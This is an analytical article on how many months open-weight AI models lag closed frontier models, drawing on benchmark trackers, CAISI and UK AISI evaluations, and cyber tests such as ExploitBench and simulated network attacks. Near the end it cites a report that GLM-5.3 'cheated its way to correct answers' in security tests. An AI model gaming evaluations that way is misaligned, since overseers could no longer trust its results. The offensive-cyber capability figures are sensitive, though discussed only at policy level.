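Several people have built lag trackers from the scores of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The one by yaroslavvb covers 324 open models and keeps the 23 that scored higher than every earlier open model. It then measures how far each one trailed the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score. The lags range from 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, to 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. In the most recent period, up to June 2026, they stayed between about 2 and 3.5 months.

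The 9.8-month figure is questionable. The tracker scores every model on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, whose tests suit the models of 2026. On that scale, DeepSeek V3 only equalled Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 scored well above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed model to surpass DeepSeek V3 was o1-preview, released in September 2024, which makes the lag three and a half months. When a test is too hard for two old models, both score near the bottom and a few lucky answers can determine their order. According to the tracker's notes, this makes the ranking of the 2023 models noisy.

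SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* argues for judging each generation of models on the benchmarks that defined the frontier at the time. For 2023 it used four tests, including grade-school mathematics and short programming problems, and scaled the scores so that the best result of the period was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9. This method is fairer to old models, but it produces a separate score gap for each era, and there is no obvious way to convert those gaps into one series of time lags.

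The lag also depends on the skill measured. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a post by an AI vendor, repeats the calculation for 18 Artificial Analysis measures. The average lag stays almost flat throughout the period, at just under five months. In coding, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other measures they fell moderately further behind. The post's title predicts a frontier open model for 3 December 2026. By Raschka's count, the best open model was 93 days behind on that date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of individual benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones, similar to the average in *Prediction*.

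Artificial Analysis also keeps changing the Intelligence Index, which makes the score gap hard to track over time. In October 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the programmer Simon Willison reported that the model had scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Artificial Analysis then released version 5, which puts 60 per cent of the weight on tests with private questions or hidden answers and relies more on long practical tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 58 but Kimi fell to 46, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, so the gap between the same two models grew from three points to twelve.

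The company's Progress Index is meant to avoid this problem. It places models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale, and its design draws on the ECI. This is one reason Raschka's figures, which use it, are easier to compare across years than those based on the Intelligence Index. By his count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175, or roughly two to six months. The ECI also gives 71 days for Llama if one counts from GPT-4o and makes no allowance for noise, so the two indices agree closely here.

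Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails closed models vary unusually widely. Raschka's estimate of three months falls between two from scaling01, a shorter one based on the Intelligence Index and a longer one based on an unofficial ECI score. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six, because he expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practical work. He also said the months were "denser now", meaning that closed models were improving faster, so each month of lag represented a larger difference in ability.

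The main estimates compare as follows.

| Source | Scale | Period | How it counts | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over score levels, near-ties count as caught up | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | ECI | January to May 2026 | Average over days, near-ties count as caught up | 4 (6 without near-ties) |
| Epoch AI, China and US | ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | Average over days, one-point margin | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
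| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | METR time horizon | To September 2026 | Distance between two fitted trends | 4.4 |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index 4.1 | To June 2026 | Each record-setting open model at release | 2.2 to 9.8 |
| Doubleword | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | Monthly series | Average across the measures | Just under 5 |
| Raschka | Progress Index | May 2024 to December 2026 | Major open releases, at release | About 2 to 6 |

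Averages over long periods mostly fall between three and a half and six months, except the one for China alone. The extremes come from single models or unusual periods. The estimates are not fully independent, because most of them use overlapping public tests and the same few open models. If developers have tuned those models to public tests, nearly every estimate in the table will be too low.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on two scales

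Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach, on 1 September 2026. The two lags that Raschka gives for Kimi, 64 days at release and 93 on 3 December, both count from that date. For any day *t* between Kimi's release and the next record-setting open one, the calculation is:

lag(*t*) = *t* − 1 September 2026

This formula doesn't depend on what closed laboratories do after September. If they had all stopped work once Fable 5.1 was out, Kimi would have been level with the frontier, yet Raschka's figure would still have climbed to 93 days. Epoch AI's method instead counts from the last day on which no closed model was better, so an open model that ties the leader has a lag of zero until someone releases a stronger closed model.

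The closed laboratories kept improving their models. By 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368. It also leads the current Intelligence Index with 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports, while Kimi is nearly 20 points lower at 46. Kimi can be that far behind even though it took only 64 days to match the best closed model of early September, because the gap in points is measured against the best closed model of December.

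The 64-day figure is final unless the scores are revised, but the 93-day figure would keep rising until a stronger open model appeared. A single release can change the standings substantially. IT之家 reported that the best open-weight model had 32 points when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the Intelligence Index in late October. A week later, Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and the best open score rose to 46.

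The 64-day lag is the relevant estimate of how long a state's exclusive use of a Fable 5.1-class model would have lasted, though benchmark scores may not carry over to military work. Neither lag shows how long an advantage based on Fable 5.2 would last, because no open model had matched it as of 3 December.

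## Estimates from held-out tests, and whether the lag is growing

A model can do well on a public benchmark because the questions circulate online and end up in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Developers can also build practice exercises that closely mimic a benchmark's tasks, which SemiAnalysis considers easy. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* likens public benchmarks to take-home tests, on which cheating is fairly easy. A held-out test keeps its questions private, which prevents contamination and makes close imitation of its tasks less likely. Estimates that rely partly or wholly on held-out tests put the lag at six to ten months, longer than most estimates from public benchmarks.

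### Eight months, by CAISI's count

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI's first evaluation, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The widest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

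In December, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 92 for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it solved 40 per cent, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5. Neither evaluation gave a lag in months.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and had committed to the set beforehand, so it could not pick tests by their results. Two of the nine were held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a working command-line program in another language. The other was the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 abstract reasoning puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen.

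| Domain | Benchmark | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | No | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | Yes | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | No | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
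| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | No | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | No | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | No | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall scores come from item response theory, as in the ECI, but CAISI treats every task as a separate exam question and assumes that all tasks respond equally steeply to ability. It also gives each of the five domains the same weight. A difference of 200 points means that the stronger model has three times the odds of solving any given task:

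odds for A / odds for B = 3^((score of A − score of B) / 200)

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a task are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58 per cent of the time. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the ratio of the odds is between 10 and 16.

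None of the benchmarks that were hard for V4 Pro shows a ratio as large as 12.5. The average scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 4.5 times V4 Pro's on PortBench and about five times on CTF-Archive-Diamond. These lower ratios are consistent with 12.5, because every benchmark includes some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail, which pull the averages together. But the 12.5 figure depends on CAISI's assumption about how the chance of solving a task changes with ability, and it does not mean that GPT-5.5 will be 12.5 times as useful.

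CAISI converted points to months by finding the American model that V4 Pro most resembled, GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. A 460-point gap and an eight-month lag imply that the American frontier was gaining almost 60 points a month. At that rate, the odds of solving a given task double in a little over two months.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result when it checked its own setup, which is some evidence that DeepSeek did not inflate its scores. DeepSeek and CAISI seem to disagree mostly about which tests to count. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. It trailed Opus by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek's report did not include those three tests.

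CAISI's results are less clear evidence of contamination than they first appear. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, yet V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more there than on either held-out test. The mathematics tests could hardly have shown a large gap, since all four models scored 90 per cent or more. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored almost the same as V4 Pro throughout, including over 70 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and only about 40 per cent on PortBench. If training to the test explains V4 Pro's drop between these two software benchmarks, it should explain GPT-5.4 mini's too. Alternatively, PortBench may just be better at distinguishing strong models from middling ones.

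The analysis of individual benchmarks that found a lag of four to six months on public tests is a larger comparison, covering nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It found a lag of eight to ten months on the private ones, which include METR's time horizons, the FrontierMath problems and two versions of ARC-AGI.

For most benchmarks, the analysts set a threshold at every five percentage points and measure the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model doing so. They record each lag under the open model's release date, which avoids the bias from leads that have not yet ended. Across the 17 benchmarks, this gives about 110 measurements.

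When one open model passes several score thresholds at once, the average lag across those thresholds is longer than the lag at the model's own score. Suppose the best open score on a test jumps from 30 to 50 per cent, and that closed models had first passed 35, 40, 45 and 50 per cent ten, eight, six and four months earlier. The new model is four months behind at its own score, but the average lag is seven months. V4 Pro's 46 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 would have much the same effect. It passed some thresholds that closed models had first passed eight or nine months earlier, and others that they had first passed in November 2025, five months earlier. So even though V4 Pro was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on this held-out puzzle test, closed models had first reached its score only about five months before it did.

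This probably accounts for part of the difference between private and public tests. The organisations that run private tests try fewer open models, so each one they try is likely to be the first recorded passing more of the thresholds. METR, for instance, had apparently not measured a Chinese model since Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The analysts drop a measurement if they judge that an untested model would probably have passed the threshold sooner, which is guesswork. They left most of these judgements to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, and overruled it in some cases, always to include a measurement.

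To keep their questions away from a Chinese developer, testers also often run open models through other companies' servers, which sometimes run a model slightly wrong and can lower its score. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to a service its developer controls or licenses, which could let the developer see them. The analysts also note that OpenAI has had access to some FrontierMath material. All of this would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. Luck also makes it look longer, because the first model to pass a threshold has often scored a little above its true level, and closed models usually get more attempts.

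The analysts suspect that the lag in practical work is longer than either set of tests suggests, because closed laboratories have more business customers to learn from and perhaps care less about benchmark scores. The analysts call this speculation, though some users report the same thing. Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' own tests, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for their daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

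In the raw figures, the lag is twice as long on private tests as on public ones. The difference is probably real but smaller than that, because almost every known flaw in the figures lengthens the private lag. A reasonable guess for the lag on tests that developers have not seen is seven months, give or take perhaps two.

### CAISI's interest and its method

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda.

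That agenda could bias the figures in either direction. A commerce secretary promoting American products would like a long lag, while an official asking for tougher export controls might prefer a short one. CAISI has also published results that are unfavourable to American companies. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* reported a shorter lag than CAISI had reported in May.

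CAISI's procedure answers several objections that apply to other private tests. It downloads the weights and runs Chinese models on its own rented chips with the developer's recommended settings, so a hosting company's mistakes can't affect the results. It tests all models in the same software framework, with the same limit on the amount of text. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI also switched off some safeguards in the closed American models, which the public cannot do. This suits a comparison of capability but somewhat overstates what an ordinary customer gets from those models.

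PortBench's secrecy is harder to defend. Publishing the benchmark would ruin it as a test, so nobody outside CAISI can check whether it is fair. CAISI promised a detailed description of the benchmark and a fuller account of its method.

The choice and weighting of tests also affect the estimated lag considerably. V4 Pro scored poorly on its only test in abstract reasoning and its only test in cybersecurity. Because each domain counts equally, each of those tests had far more influence than any of the three in mathematics. Another equally defensible weighting would have produced a shorter lag.

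CAISI's next evaluation shows how much the estimated lag depends on the tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, down from eight for V4 Pro less than two months earlier. Yet the two Chinese models scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they share. The exception was CTF-Archive, where GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and V4 Pro 32. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was slightly behind.

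CAISI fixed its tests in advance for each evaluation, but changed them between evaluations. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, and with it the whole domain of abstract reasoning, and added ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill. PortBench was now the only capability test with private questions. At least some of the fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six therefore probably came from the change of tests.

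GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb's calculation, and six months behind on CAISI's tests. The two estimates differ much more for V4 Pro, at 2.2 and eight months. In late 2026, *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, put Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Epoch AI's stricter count put open models six months behind in 2026. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore high, but not so far from the others that only a political motive could explain it.

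### What release dates hide

Even a perfect test can't correct for the time laboratories hold models back before release. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. According to Epoch AI's figures, an open model, DeepSeek-V2, matched GPT-4 about 14 months after that release. Measured from the end of GPT-4's training, the lag was about 21 months, minus the time between the end of DeepSeek-V2's own training and its release.

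More recent delays seem to be shorter. SemiAnalysis assumes that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Claude Fable 5. Safety testing takes up some of this time, and governments can add to it. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that the Trump administration was still debating in late June how best to release Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model because of concerns about safety and national security.

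CAISI's July results include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, and so give a rare view of a model that most people could not use. It scored 80 per cent on PortBench, against 78 for GPT-5.5, and 90 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, against 87 for Opus 4.8. Both of the other models were publicly available. By these measures, a government with early access to Mythos Preview had little more general ability than the public could buy that summer, although it got that ability earlier. Mythos Preview was much further ahead on ExploitBench, which tests the kind of skill that led Anthropic to restrict it.

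Chinese developers' dates can mislead in the other direction, because a company may sell a model as a service before it publishes the weights. For Kimi K3, in July 2026, the planned delay was 11 days. Counting from the publication of the weights, as Raschka does, makes Moonshot look up to 11 days further behind than it was. These delays are much shorter than those at American laboratories.

Independent testing is also harder while a model is available only as a service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before the weights were due, says the two governments' testers ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. It gives no figure for general ability, so the press debated K3 that month without one from CAISI.

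In a comparison between countries, the closed laboratories' release delays are probably the larger source of error, so the United States has probably had most capabilities for longer than the published lag suggests. The usual lag is about right for a smaller state that depends on downloads, because it gets a capability only when the weights are released.

### Whether the lag is growing

Whether the lag is growing depends on how fast open and closed models are improving relative to each other. If both improve at a steady rate on the same scale, then:

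change in the lag per month = 1 − (rate of open models / rate of closed models)

If open models gain 40 points a month and closed ones 50, the lag grows by a fifth of a month every month, or 2.4 months a year. If the rates are equal, the lag stays the same. A modest error in estimating either rate can make a growing lag look like a shrinking one.

In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The same pattern appears on the public and the private tests, which share no benchmarks, so it is less likely to be the result of contamination or a few bad tests. The trend for Chinese open models alone is nearly identical as far back as July 2024.

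But the low point makes a poor baseline. R1 came out unusually soon after the first reasoning model, so almost any later release would look slow by comparison. Even if lags vary from one release to the next with no upward trend, a series that starts at its minimum will seem to grow. The two sets of tests are also less independent than they look, because both results depend heavily on R1.

CAISI's charts show straight trend lines for American and Chinese models, and the Decoder describes the May chart as showing a widening gap. CAISI itself writes only that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which sounds more like a constant lag. In July, CAISI fitted the lines only to models from o1 onwards that had set a record for their country, so each line is based on few releases.

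Other series are flatter. The Decoder reports that the gap between American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has stayed roughly constant. That gap is measured in points, so if closed models are now improving faster, it represents fewer months than it used to. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, which averages 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, finds almost no change in the time lag. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months to four, but Epoch changed its method in between. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, finds that the lag in cybersecurity has narrowed.

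Qian cites the ECI as evidence that China is nowhere close to catching up. That is right, but a lag that isn't shrinking may be constant rather than growing. In July Zvi noted that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score for Kimi K3 was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. On that evidence, the release that many newspapers took for a breakthrough was about what the trend predicted.

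Rankings are an even worse guide to the trend. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released several new models. SemiAnalysis calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the most recent period, compared with every 213 days in the early years.

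### Cycles of invention and copying

SemiAnalysis thinks the gap repeatedly opens and closes rather than following a single trend. A leading laboratory finds a new method, trains a model with it and jumps ahead. Other laboratories then work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap, until someone finds the next method. SemiAnalysis distinguishes three eras so far: early scaling, in which developers mainly made models larger; reasoning, which began with o1-preview in September 2024; and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), which it dates from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

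SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself. On its reasoning-era tests, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1, and an updated R1 did not close the gap until May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. On the benchmarks where the original R1 passed o1-preview, the lag was 4.3 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

SemiAnalysis concludes from this that the time open models need to match the first closed model of an era halves with each era, a trend it calls "remarkably consistent". But the trend rests on only three eras and depends on which model marks the start of each. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' own tests, but SemiAnalysis starts the agent era with Opus because most experts considered it the more reliable product. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell by less than a third from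 the previous era, from 8.5 months to six.

SemiAnalysis also reduced the risk of memorisation by choosing mostly newer tests for the agent era, but developers can still train on similar tasks. If they did so more in 2026 than in 2024, some of the apparent acceleration comes from better preparation for tests. SemiAnalysis itself says public benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work.

The idea of cycles is more convincing than the halving because it explains how careful people can find opposite trends in the same two years. The lag was small in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI was making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter, then grew after o1-preview and fell again with R1. The trend is upward if measured from R1 onwards, but downward if measured from the launch of one era to the launch of the next. Neither trend is a good forecast, because the lag over the next year depends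 mostly on whether a closed laboratory finds another new method and how quickly others can copy it.

On the evidence up to late 2026, the lag has fluctuated without a clear long-term trend. It was unusually small in January 2025, and open models have probably fallen further behind since then. The stronger claim that they are falling steadily further behind rests mainly on starting the comparison in that month and on a few trend lines.

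### The estimate of "up to nine months"

In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. It started from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and added the likely effects of new American chip restrictions and better defences against distillation. It did not explain how it arrived at nine months.

Little measurement supports the figure. Mozilla's announcement of its first report on open models gave a performance gap of 3 per cent but no lag in months, and Mozilla's later estimate of 4.4 months falls inside the range that Tom's Hardware used. Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch AI for a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That appears to be an October finding, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists as a lag in cyber capabilities, not general ability.

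The news behind the estimate came from a Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times. Unnamed people close to Z.ai told Reuters that the company had missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and might not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. People close to Moonshot said it expected the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad, and one thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to about the middle of 2027.

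A nine-month lag is still possible. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from 1 September 2026, so on Raschka's running count the lag would reach nine months at the start of June 2027 if no better open-weight model had appeared by then. For that to happen, Moonshot would have to be as late as the source fears, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and the American makers of open models would all have to fail to beat a model from the previous autumn. That would be a long gap by recent standards.

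Analysts quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) expect the effects to differ between companies and over time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that measures against distillation will affect updates to existing models first, while limits on remote computing will mainly delay the large training runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than other companies on data centres abroad, and calls 2027 "a critical year" for Chinese chips. The commerce department will decide on exemptions case by case.

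Estimates of around nine months were already common before November. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at "only six to nine months" and used that figure to argue that every month counts. In May, before any of the new restrictions, CAISI measured a lag of eight months. If Chinese models are nine months behind in 2027, the change will look dramatic compared with Mozilla's estimate but very small compared with CAISI's.

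## The lag in cyber capability

The public evidence on the lag is better for hacking than for any other military use of AI. Armed forces and intelligence services break into computer networks, and testers can build a network, let a model attack it and measure how far it gets. Such a test is much closer to real military work than a mathematics problem is. The British and American testing institutes publish results for open and closed models side by side, and Epoch AI compiles a cyber index. The defence contractor Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index scores leading models on finding software flaws and on how far they get through an intrusion.

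The estimates from Epoch AI, CAISI, Mozilla and the Artificial Analysis trackers include no similar measure of the lag in targeting, operational planning or intelligence analysis. There are reports of AI being used for such tasks. Semafor, for example, cites a New York Times story that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with mostly closed AI. But that doesn't show whether a model six months older would have served them just as well, which a measure of the lag would need to show.

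### Four months on tasks, seven on a network

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks in particular skills, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit a technical person new to security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

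GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, although it put the model six months behind in overall ability.

The second test is a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps in sequence without human help, which AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

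AISI concludes from these results that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. In its earlier tests, of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Those tests were internal, so outsiders can't check how similar the two comparisons are. On the network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking. V4 Pro was at least seven months behind on that test, which is at or above the top of AISI's new range.

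Every closed model in these comparisons also predates April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps and don't support any conclusions about capabilities other than cyber.

The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could run V4 Pro 71 times on the network for the price of one Opus run, though repeating the run wouldn't help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

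### One success in ten

Later in July, while the press debated whether Kimi K3 had erased America's lead, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model on the same network and on ExploitBench. This Carnegie Mellon University benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, called an exploit, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. At the highest stage, arbitrary code execution, the attacker can take over the target.

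| | Leading US closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws on which the model reached the highest stage | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The figures for the closed models are averages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives more precise ExploitBench scores of 76.2, 32.2 and 24.4 per cent. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests. They called their assessment preliminary and did not convert the gap to months.

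Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

### First success and reliable success

The lag looks quite short if one counts only first successes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network, in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days (just over three and a half months) later. In July, open models still lagged on reliable success, because none had come close to six or seven completions in ten attempts.

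Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts when AISI first tested it, according to Digital Today, so Kimi K3 may have been about as reliable in July as GPT-5.5 was in April. It was very probably less reliable than the best closed models of July.

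How much reliability matters depends on whether the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in seven attempts, and a 90 per cent chance in 22. A model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time needs only two attempts to pass 90 per cent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is unlikely to be fully true because a model may fail repeatedly for the same reason.

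A criminal group that attacks hundreds of poorly defended companies can tolerate failing against most of them. The threat to those companies begins once a model can succeed occasionally, so the date of first success matters to both the attackers and the defenders. A military attack usually has a particular target and often a particular day, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. A state therefore needs reliable success, and the closed models' lead is larger there than for first success.

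Results from the simulated network are weak evidence of how a model would perform against a well-guarded target. The network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path built in on purpose. The institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it initial access.

Defenders who use AI also want reliability, because they have to find nearly every flaw an attacker might. But they can run a model on their own software as often as they like without alerting anyone, so a cheap but unreliable open model is more useful to them than to an armed force planning an attack.

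GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, also shows the difference between succeeding once and succeeding reliably. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2. In separate tests, leading closed models completed nine of ten scenarios and 12 of 12, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

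Even the closed models often fail on Irregular's benchmark. Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent of runs, the highest score that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists, and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 per cent.

### GLM-5.3 and the jump of April 2026

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Because the general index contains almost no cyber tests, Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks and refits the whole index (*Domain-specific ECI*). It then holds the difficulty and steepness of every benchmark fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

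Epoch AI scales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so comparing the two can't show whether hacking ability is improving faster than other skills. The cyber index can still show a lag, because rescaling doesn't change which model reached a given score first. The estimate is not independent of AISI's, because the June version of the index included AISI's tasks and networks among its benchmarks. It is also uncertain. In June, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months.

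Anthropic's comparison implies a shorter lag. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts in their ExploitBench runs, and Mythos Preview in 56. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks after the announcement to test and strengthen its safety controls. The weights were therefore due at the end of August, which makes the lag less than five months by this comparison.

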